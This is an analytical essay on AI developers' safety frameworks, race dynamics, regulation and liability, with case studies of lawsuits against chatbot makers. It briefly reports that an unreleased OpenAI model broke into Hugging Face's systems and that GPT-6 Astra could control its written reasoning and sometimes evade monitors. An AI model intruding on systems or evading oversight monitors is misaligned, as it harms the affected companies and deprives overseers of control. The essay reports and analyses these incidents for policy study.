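Most leading developers publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities will lead them to add safeguards or stop. OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models after taking steps to reduce the danger. The change is smaller than it sounds because the earlier limit applied to the risk left after safeguards.

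Under the revised *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI releases a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability only after it has sufficiently minimized the risks. A rule like this makes offsetting part of company policy, because each improvement in safeguards lets the company release a model that it would otherwise have had to hold back.

The same revision let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. That would be a response to competition and would involve no safety gain. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) also reports allegations that OpenAI ran many safety tests on earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Even if the allegations are true, they don't connect the weaker testing to better safeguards.

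Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is a clearer case of loosening without a safety gain. The company dropped its promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic (2026) cited ambiguous danger thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards for the most capable models that one company might be unable to build alone. One executive told TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. So Anthropic gave up the promise partly because safety was harder than it had hoped, which is nearly the opposite of offsetting. However, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research center on AI policy, points out that the company did not lower any of its existing protections.

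In a later change, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons on May 26, two weeks before it released Fable 5, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). It said that the new wording tracked the danger better. The date makes this change look more suspicious, but the old threshold may not have been an obstacle, because Anthropic had already judged in April that catastrophic risk from such weapons would remain low even if it released Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic also wrote that its policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview, so someone who looked for restraint only in the frameworks would have missed that decision, the most visible example of the year.

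### Whether there is enough restraint to offset

A developer can offset safety gains with more scale or speed only if it was holding back because of the danger, and some writers on AI risk think developers now hold back very little.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, describes several incidents. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. In February 2026 Google released an update to a Gemini model that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test. Google at first defended the release by citing the earlier model's risk evaluations, and later said that it had run additional safety tests. Holden Karnofsky,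 who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy had created great pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result.

But safety worries seem to have restrained at least some developers in the summer of 2026. Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public for nine weeks after announcing it. OpenAI slowed down after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early signs that another model, Astra, had dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. New monitoring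 used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitored.

As the theory of offsetting predicts, OpenAI then restarted the large run on August 28, once the new security requirements were in place (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was also better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors rely on, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

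No published study has measured how much of a safety gain AI developers spend. The closest data are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). On August 7, the company restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, computing for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while computing for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. By these figures, Astra-class work had taken about a quarter of the total before the restriction, and the total fell by only about 2 percent.

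This was a response to a tighter rule, so it does not measure offsetting, but it does show that a company can hold back one dangerous model without slowing down overall. The skeptics therefore seem to be right about the general pace of AI development but wrong about the most dangerous models. Developers have held those back for weeks or months, mainly because of their hacking abilities, and released them once they trusted the safeguards. If future models become similarly dangerous in biology, developers will have more reason to hold them back, so there will be more restraint for better safeguards to undo.

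## When paying for the harm is not enough

OpenAI and Anthropic released their most dangerous models once they trusted the safeguards. If that trust was misplaced, paying for the harm afterwards would not undo the decision. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes can still choose the wrong scale. It expands too far if it underestimates the harm or if part of what it gains by moving fast comes at its rivals' expense, and it stops too early if much of the benefit of its systems goes to people it can't charge.

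### Underestimating the harm

A developer pays damages only after the harm occurs, so it has to choose its scale using its own estimate of the harm. The developer in the earlier example pays for all the harm its product causes, which is 40 per unit. It installs a filter that it believes will cut the harm to 20 per unit, and it grows from 6 units to 8. Before the filter, the net benefit to everybody was 180. The table shows what happens if the filter works less well than the developer thinks.

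| True harm per unit with the filter | Net benefit if scale stays at 6 | Net benefit if scale rises to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 320 |
| 30 | 240 | 240 |
| 35 | 210 | 200 |
| 40 | 180 | 160 |

If the filter removes only half as much harm as the developer believes, the expansion achieves nothing. If the filter is useless, everyone together ends up worse off than before, even though the developer pays all 320 in damages instead of the 160 it had budgeted. The developer will probably correct its estimate the following year, because thefts from customers are common enough for it to learn from them quickly. If the risk were instead a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year, it would most likely learn nothing for decades.

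*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) works out what a regulator should do about a developer like this. The model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can sell its AI system to everybody or only to a limited group, as a test. In the second, it decides whether to sell to everybody or withdraw the system, by which time it may know the test results. Each user benefits but also adds to a harm that falls on the whole population, such as fraud or political polarization.

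Nobody knows at the start how bad the harm is. The model treats it as the square of an unknown number whose average is zero, so a larger error in either direction does more damage. Expected harm therefore equals the variance of that number, which means that the less anyone knows about the system, the more harm they should expect. Testing reduces this uncertainty. The chance of learning something from *m* testers is (*m*/*k*)^*a*, where *k* is the number of testers that guarantees an answer and *a* lies between 0 and 1, so the first few testers add the most.

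Left alone, the developer sells too widely, because it bears the harm only as one household among many, or not at all. If it must pay for whatever harm the system does to everyone else, and it agrees with the rest of society on how likely each outcome is, its expected profit differs from total welfare only by a constant, the income that households would have had anyway. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the developer then tests, releases and withdraws the system in the way that is best for society. This extends Shavell's argument for strict liability to decisions about testing.

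The proof fails if the developer is more optimistic about its system's safety than everyone else, because it then expects to pay less than society expects it to pay. The resulting distortion equals the gap between the two estimates of the harm per user, multiplied by the number of users. A developer that is certain its system is harmless expects to pay nothing, so it will always release the system, however strict the law.

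One fix is to charge the developer in advance, using the regulator's estimate instead of the developer's. In this model the charge mostly works, but an optimistic developer still makes two mistakes. It underestimates any harm it would suffer itself, and it tests on too many people because it expects good results that lead to a full release. A regulator who knew exactly what the developer believed could adjust the charge to correct both mistakes and get the efficient result. But the adjustments would lower the charge for pessimists, so every developer would have a reason to sound more worried than it was.

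This failure affects the size of the test but not the final decision to release. By the second period the regulator has the test results, so it can charge nothing for a system it considers worth releasing and the full sale price for one it doesn't. Every developer will then make the right final decision, whatever it believes. But a single tax rate can't lead every developer to run a test of the right size, because it has to suit the average developer. The most optimistic developers test on too many people and the least optimistic on too few.

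### A limited release, then approval

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose limiting the number of people in a test instead of taxing the developer. When uncertainty is low, the regulator lets the developer sell to everyone at once. When uncertainty is high, the regulator caps the number of people in the test, looks at the results, and then either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator. Each one wants to test on at least as many people as the cap allows, so they all end up at the cap. A tax could achieve the same result only if it worked like a cap, by confiscating the revenue of any developer that tested on a different number of people.

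If the developer can't reverse a release, the second stage of the scheme is useless, and the regulator can only allow the release or forbid it. A developer can shut down an online service overnight, as Anthropic showed when it suspended Fable 5 in June, but it can't retrieve copies of a model that people have downloaded.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, looks a good deal like the first stage. Guerreiro and colleagues write that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would limit its own sales to learn about risks to society. One important difference is that Anthropic itself judged the results and decided when its safeguards were good enough for a wider release. In the proposal, the regulator makes that decision because a developer may be wrongly confident in its own safeguards.

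The model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, which makes the regulator right by definition. This assumption deserves some suspicion. If real regulators are too pessimistic, they will keep useful systems off the market and nobody will discover the mistake. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two don't disagree by much. They think the American reliance on lawsuits suits that situation, while the European Union's bans and supervised testing suit deep disagreement.

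The model also assumes that developers are the optimists, but the public record on this is mixed. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, the median estimate for an extinction-level event was 5 percent. Some pioneers of the field, such as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, dismiss such fears as overblown. But the typical developer's beliefs matter less than those of the most optimistic one, because that developer will tend to release first. Even if developers judged the risk correctly on average, the public would be exposed to the decisions of whichever one underestimated it most.

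Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given a more respectable reason for early release. He told an interviewer that he thinks the risks are real but that the only way to deal with them is to "ship product and learn." The model partly supports him, because in it only use reveals the harm, and some testing is always worth doing when a system is too risky for full release. But it doesn't support testing on the whole population if a small sample would do.

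Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more favorable to charges set in advance. In his model, scientists divide their effort between two versions of a technology, either of which may turn out to be harmful. A regulator charges the sellers of each version its expected harm and doesn't adjust the charge afterwards. Under a technical assumption about how research effort turns into success, this produces the highest expected welfare. The same tax influences both which version customers choose and which one scientists work on.

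Gans gets this result partly because everybody in his model agrees on the probability of harm, so the regulator has no hidden beliefs to worry about. Guerreiro and colleagues point to this as the difference between the two papers. In their model, a charge also leads to the right decision about final release, so the practical disagreement is small and mainly concerns how many people a developer should be able to test on before anyone knows much about the risk.

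Gans warns that it may be politically hard to tax a technology nobody has used yet. If the regulator waits for proof of harm, it will tax the tested version but not its untested competitor, and this will draw customers and research toward a version that may be just as bad. Liability avoids this, because people who adopt the untested version know they will have to pay if it proves harmful. Gans finds that liability works better than bans and other restrictions in many cases. A frontier AI model is nearly always the untested version, so a regulator that taxed only known harms would tax older models and miss the newest ones.

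Customers can also be too optimistic. If they ignore the harm a system does to them, such as by weakening their memory or judgment, they will pay as much for it as for a harmless one. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this can distort release decisions more than harm to strangers does, because the developer neither suffers the harm nor loses revenue from it. Staged approval still works, provided the regulator counts the harm to users.

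### Prizes won from rivals

Part of the reward for speed doesn't benefit society, because one developer gains only what another loses. If a company releases its model a month early and wins a contract that would have gone to a rival, the customer may be slightly better off for that month, but the contract has only moved from one company to the other.

Suppose that each unit of scale wins our developer an extra 20 in this way. It still pays for the whole harm of 40 per unit, so it ends up with

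100*x* − 5*x*² + 20*x* − 40*x*

and grows to 8 units instead of 6. A developer that faced no rivals but left 20 of the harm unpaid would choose the same scale. In general, a race prize of *r* per unit of scale does the same thing to scale as leaving *r* of harm unpaid. Net benefit falls from 180 to 160, because the rivals' losses cancel the prize. If *r* were above 60, the developer would grow so large that its product did more harm than good, even though it paid for every injury.

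When a filter cuts the harm to 20, the developer grows from 8 units to 10, and net benefit rises from 160 to 300. It would have risen to 320 if the developer had stayed at 8, so the extra scale loses 20. The expansion would raise net benefit if the prize were below 10. Unpaid harm gives the same results, except that it grows as the developer expands and can eventually cancel the whole safety gain. The race prize does damage only by pushing scale too high, and the filter raises net benefit by 140 however large the prize is.

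The real rewards for reaching the market first with a highly capable model are probably large. Friedman says they include market share, easier access to capital and possibly geopolitical influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of a commercial prize from the effect of harm that developers don't pay for. In Gan's model, three developers each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The more they spend, the sooner they reach AI that surpasses human scientists, and the less time safety researchers have before each step. A catastrophe at any of the three wipes out all of them. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning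 the prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

In the main scenario, racing developers spend half of their computing on capability, cover the distance in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the race so that developers would choose to spend half. Each of the three developers ignores the two thirds of the danger from its research that falls on the other two. The table shows what happens when that share changes, or when speed no longer affects the prize.

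| Case | Computing spent on capability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race, developers ignore the danger to rivals | 50% | 75% |
| Race, developers count all the danger they add | 3.1% | 33% |
| No race, developers ignore the danger to rivals | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all, set for their joint benefit | 0.06% | 6% |

The second row is the closest this literature comes to testing the claim that paying is enough. Counting all the danger lowers the risk by 42 points, so it is well worth doing, but the risk is still more than five times as high as under the common rule. This is because delay costs a racing developer more. Under the common rule, a month's delay costs 0.25 percent of the companies' value, because profits arrive later. A racing developer also loses 2.5 percent to its rivals, because its odds of winning fall. It therefore refuses a delay unless the delay removes eleven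 times as much danger as the common rule would require.

These figures are not forecasts. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, counting all the danger closes about four fifths of the gap, and the race matters less. The common rule maximizes only the developers' own expected value, so it isn't the social optimum. It leaves out customers, who would wait 69 months for the results, and everything the rest of the world would lose in a catastrophe. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Even when developers pay in full for the harm, there is still a prize for winning the race.

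In Gan's model, developers also offset part of any safety gain. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if nobody changed speed. But the racing developers raise their capability spending from 50 to 61 percent of computing, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. In the cases he tries, this extra spending cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. The common rule also allows more capability research when safety improves, raising it from 0.06 to 0.22 percent of computing. So some offsetting is in the companies' joint interest even without a race, but the race makes them start from a speed that was already too high.

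Robert Trager and colleagues get a starker result from a model of the trade-off between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version with Trager, explains it with an example in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before. In the model, each level of safety limits the performance a company can reach. The breakthrough raises that limit, so a company can have more safety at the same performance, or more performance at the same safety. A company that fears losing to a rival may use all of the gain to improve performance.

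An exception arises when companies have already reached the highest performance they can get at a reasonable cost. They can use a safety gain only to be safer, so every improvement lowers the risk. Safety research therefore does the most good among companies that care least about safety, and small improvements may do little among moderately careful ones. Safety research can even raise total risk in this model, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice, because it happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins.

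The benefits matter too, though. If a company uses a safety breakthrough entirely to improve performance, people get better systems at the old level of risk. That may be a good trade, but it is a bad one if the extra performance is valuable mostly because it beats a competitor.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some evidence on how people behave when the risk is their own. Pairs of participants raced by choosing safe or unsafe development at each step. An unsafe choice paid more and moved the player forward faster, but it raised that player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Participants who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. This was only a two-person game, and companies have boards, lawyers and more time to think. But unpaid harm can't explain the risk-taking, because the players bore the harm themselves.

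### Slowing down together

If a race prize drives developers to move too fast, each should be willing to slow down provided the others do too. Their leaders said roughly this in 2026. At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement." Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use the exchange to introduce a model of the problem in *Racing to Ruin*.

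In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It said that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow." In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and named commercial incentives as a cause of the danger. Altman and Elon Musk backed him, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Less than a year earlier, Friedman had quoted Musk as saying that superintelligence was coming whether he built it or not, so he would rather be "a participant" than a spectator.

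Statements like these are easy to make, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces are still pushing for acceleration. A joint slowdown could also suit the companies for reasons unrelated to safety, since firms that agree to compete less can usually charge more. Gan acknowledges that a common rule would raise questions of competition policy, and he distinguishes limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Still, a company that paid for all its harm and gained nothing from overtaking others could choose the best scale for itself, with no need to ask anyone else to slow down.

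A developer that slows down alone accomplishes little in Gan's model. If one of the three developers adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their capability spending from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Gan argues that it won't slow the race because it doesn't address speed. He estimates that even if it led every developer to raise its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of computing, the racing developers would speed up and the risk would still be 54 percent.

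Fudenberg and Koh explain why an agreement might hold or collapse. In their model, two firms advance a technology, and the further the leader goes, the greater the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. While the danger is low, each firm keeps going whatever the other does, but once it is high enough, each would stop if the other did. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both will stop by the point where a firm would find the next step too dangerous even if it expected its rival to stand still. A monopolist would stop no later than that, and in several of the cases they work out, the two stopping points are close together.

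If a firm that stops could stand still for a long time before its rival finds out, both may decide never to stop. When each firm thinks the other is quite likely a fanatic who will never stop, the race always ends in disaster. Better monitoring usually helps, but at middling levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which can prevent a stop that would otherwise have happened.

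The firms in this model lose everything in a disaster but ignore the rival's loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines the same problem in a race between two players who each lose an amount *D* in a disaster. Both deploy too early because each counts only its own *D*, although the total loss is 2*D*. In some conditions they race even though they expect a net loss. Making each player liable for the full 2*D* ends this self-defeating race. Sharing the prize also helps, by making it less attractive to be first.

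Friedman proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophes whose damages exceed what the company at fault can pay. His proposal is mainly about that shortfall, but he also thinks it would weaken the race, since each company would have a financial reason to watch its competitors and agree on safety standards with them. Collective liability would probably help with the danger that developers now impose on each other, but it wouldn't reduce the prize for coming first. In Gan's terms, it would move the industry from the first row of the table toward the second, but not past it.

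A government could also try to influence a race through the price of computing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing may make competing developers safer or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as computing grows. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can raise safety by discouraging rivals from taking risks to catch up, but the government has to pick the right developer and keep backing it.

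### Benefits the developer can't collect

So far the errors have all been toward too much scale. Suppose instead that the developer pays for all the harm, 40 per unit, but collects only half of the benefits. It ends up with

50*x* − 2.5*x*² − 40*x*

and stops at 2 units, although 6 would be best. Net benefit is 100 instead of 180. Now a filter cuts the harm to 20. The developer triples its scale to 6, and net benefit rises to 300. If it had stayed at 2, net benefit would have been only 140. Total harm goes up from 80 to 120, but the expansion is most of what makes the filter valuable. Even at 6 units the developer is too small, since 8 would now be best.

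In this situation, making the developer pay less would also help. If it collected half of the benefits and paid for half of the harm, it would choose 6 units before the filter and 8 after it, which are the right numbers. In general, the share of the harm that a developer pays for should match the share of the benefits that it collects. Some harm may therefore go unpaid without reducing efficiency, though the victims would still bear it. A subsidy for the uncollected benefits would work just as well and would allow the victims to be fully compensated.

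The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers received most of the rest. At that share, the developer in the example would earn about 2 on its first and most valuable unit and pay 40 for the harm, so it would not launch a product that could have been worth 180.

The effect of uncollected benefits depends on who receives them. As in Shavell's taxi example, a business can choose the right scale even when its customers enjoy large gains, because the last customer values the service at roughly what she pays. Bargains for earlier customers don't affect whether it is profitable to serve one more, but they do affect whether a company builds an expensive new model, since it has to recover the cost of training from what it collects. Benefits to people who aren't customers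 distort both decisions. If a drug company uses an AI model to find a cure, its competitors learn from the discovery, and no one charges the patients' families for what they gain. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease just a few years before medicine could cure it. To a family in that position, getting a technology a few years sooner is worth far more than its developer could earn from them.

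AI companies may collect a larger share of the value they create than past innovators did. Few companies can afford to train the strongest models, they keep the methods secret, and they charge for each use. In the extreme case modeled by Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer is a monopolist that charges each household the most it would pay and so takes the entire benefit to its users. Real developers face more competition. Anthropic charged less than half as much for Fable 5 as for Mythos Preview, and it expected many rivals to catch up within a year. Prices that fall this quickly leave a good deal of the value with customers. Developers' share could easily be several times Nordhaus's 2 percent and still be well below half.

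A developer can face both uncollected benefits, which lead it to choose too small a scale, and race prizes, which lead it to choose too large a one. If it collects half of the benefits, wins 20 per unit from its rivals and pays for all of the harm, it chooses 6 units when the harm is 40 per unit, which happens to be the best scale. But when the filter cuts the harm to 20, it chooses 10 units, past the best scale of 8, and net benefit is 300, the same as if it had stayed at 6.

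The two errors stop canceling as the technology gets safer. At the best scale, the last unit is worth only as much as the harm it does, so when the harm per unit falls, the part of that unit's value that the developer doesn't collect falls too. The prize for beating a rival stays as large as before, so the race has more influence over the developer's choice. The balance probably also differs between decisions. Letting another million people use an existing model wins little from competitors and may do a lot of good that nobody pays for, so there is a decent case for offsetting there. The prize is largest for training the next and most capable model a few months sooner.

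## Harms to people who can sue

How much of the harm a developer pays for depends on whether anyone can make it pay. The examples so far assumed a figure for paid harm. With real companies, it is easiest to start with the harms most like ordinary accidents, where somebody gets hurt, knows it and can hire a lawyer. Courts have long experience with such cases.

### Five questions

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules. Two favor lawsuits. If a company understands its risks better than an official could, it makes sense to let the company choose its precautions and pay for the results. Lawsuits also tend to cost less to run, since courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while inspectors have to check everybody. The other two are weaknesses of lawsuits. An injurer may not have enough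 money to pay for the harm, or may never be sued because many people each lose a little, the harm takes years to appear, or nobody can trace it to its source.

Shavell thought that societies choose fairly sensibly between liability and regulation, leaving ordinary accidents mostly to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows why neither is enough alone. Regulators don't know each company's risks, and companies that might escape a suit or go bankrupt take too little care.

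Ability to pay and the chance of a suit decide how much of the harm a developer bears. They break down into five questions, which apply to any harm:

1. **Is there an identifiable victim?** Someone has to know that she was hurt and that an AI system was involved. In van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the example is a woman whose bank login a criminal steals with the help of AI. She may never find out that AI had anything to do with it.
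2. **Does the law recognize the loss?** Courts award money for injuries, damaged property and copied books. They award nothing to a voter who believed a fake news story.
3. **Can the victim prove the cause?** She has to connect the developer's conduct to her injury, often through another company or a criminal. Under negligence law she must also show that a recognized precaution would have prevented it. Weil gives the example of a criminal who gets around a model's safeguards and runs a huge internet scam. If the developer did all the standard testing, it would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak.
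4. **Can the defendant pay?** A court can award any sum, but the victim collects no more than the company's assets and insurance.
5. **Does any rule or contract block the claim?** A 2005 American law protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns. A contract can cap damages or send a dispute to private arbitration.

A victim needs a yes to the first four questions and a no to the fifth, so most of the harm can go uncompensated even when the odds at each step are good. If four out of five of the victims who reach each question get past it, only about a third get past all five.

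### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, found afterwards that he had spent months in a virtual romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. She sued the company and Google that October. Other families also sued, with claims including negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle several of the suits. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability.

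Google's involvement mattered for the fourth question. Character.AI was a young company, but in 2024 Google had rehired its two founders and licensed some of its technology in a $2.7 billion deal. The families' lawyers argued that the founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google. Whatever the companies paid settled only the claims of the families who sued. A family that never went to court gets nothing from it, and the next family to sue has to prove its case from the beginning.

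The suits may also have affected scale. In October 2025, as they accumulated, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats. A developer should respond this way when it expects a group of users to cost it more than the group is worth to it. But the Federal Trade Commission was investigating chatbots' effects on children at the time, so the ban can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

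OpenAI has not settled the best-known case against it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in 2025, and his parents allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach." Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. OpenAI has denied that its product was responsible. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California courts before adding four more on October 14. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described families who were still fighting in San Francisco to establish whether the law can hold the company responsible.

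The cause of a suicide is hard to prove, because a company can argue that the person was already ill. But unlike most accident victims, the families have a written record of everything the chatbot told the user. One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions.

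A claim is harder to prove when the user hurts somebody else. A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and did not owe anyone a warning. American courts usually excuse a company if it could not have foreseen a third person's crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies will find it awkward to call misuse unforeseeable because they have publicly warned about it. Some courts, however, have protected gun makers even from suits over foreseeable crimes, and each American state could set its own rule for AI.

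Governments can sue when victims don't. On October 14, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, and Florida had sued in June. The eight mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe without good grounds and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also cite the break-in at Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's models, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. Penalties in such cases would add to OpenAI's paid harm even if none of the money reached an injured person.

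### Half a million pirated books

The largest known payment was for a different kind of harm. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over its use of their books to train Claude. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was not illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent of them.

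The class's lawyers get about $101.5 million of the settlement, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The judge rejected objections that the lawyers would get too much and the authors too little, as TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports. In September the court approved a notice that the first payments should go out by November 15, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026).

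This dispute scores well on all five questions. The pirate libraries' catalogs showed whose books Anthropic had taken. American copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim damages within a fixed range without proving how much money she lost. Anthropic could afford the bill, and the authors had signed no contract with it. The settlement left out books that lacked a timely copyright registration, so not every author benefited.

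For each book it covers, the $3,000 payment is probably far more than the author lost in sales because of Anthropic's copy. But it only compensates for how Anthropic acquired the books, not for the training, which Alsup found lawful, or for any income authors lose when readers turn to AI-written text. And because it is a fixed sum for a past act, it stays the same whether Claude has a million users or a billion. It therefore gives developers a strong reason to buy their books next time but hardly any reason to choose a smaller scale.

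### When a business's chatbot makes the mistake

Disputes over AI systems that deal with the public for a company have so far involved much smaller sums. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares for a trip after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars for the difference in fares, or about 812 dollars with interest and fees.

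Air Canada paid Moffatt back what he had lost, and the company that built the chatbot was not a party to the case. Any share the builder owed depended on its contract with the airline. An agent that can move money, delete records or sign agreements for a business can do far more damage than a chatbot that gives bad information about fares, but the obvious party for a customer to sue will still be the business she dealt with.

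### Why even these harms go partly unpaid

Most injured people never sue. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio and colleagues, 1991) compared hospital records in New York with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries led to a claim. Patients at least know which hospital treated them, but someone whose savings or mental health suffered because of an AI system may not know what went wrong, or may feel too ashamed to tell a stranger. Others have lost too little to interest a lawyer.

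People who do sue may wait years for a judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and most viable claims settle before a court rules. Delay also makes the harm cheaper for the developer. If money is worth 10 percent a year to a company, paying a bill five years late costs it only 62 percent as much, unless the court adds interest. But the company has to pay its own lawyers throughout, even if it wins.

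**Contracts shift the cost to business customers.** OpenAI's 2025 terms capped its liability at one year's fees for a business, and at $100 or one year's fees, whichever was greater, for a consumer. A start-up might pay $200,000 a year for a model to run an agent that pays household bills. If a flaw in the model let thieves steal $3 million from the start-up's customers, the start-up would owe them refunds but could recover at most $200,000 from the developer under such terms.

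Liability caps need not distort anything if the start-up understands the danger and pays less for the model. But start-ups can't inspect the inside of a model, and they have little bargaining power when three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. Some may go bankrupt and leave their customers with the loss. Victims who didn't sign the contract aren't bound by the caps and can still sue the developer directly. Some contracts also move the cost toward developers. Since 2023, OpenAI has promised to defend its business customers against copyright claims over what its models produce.

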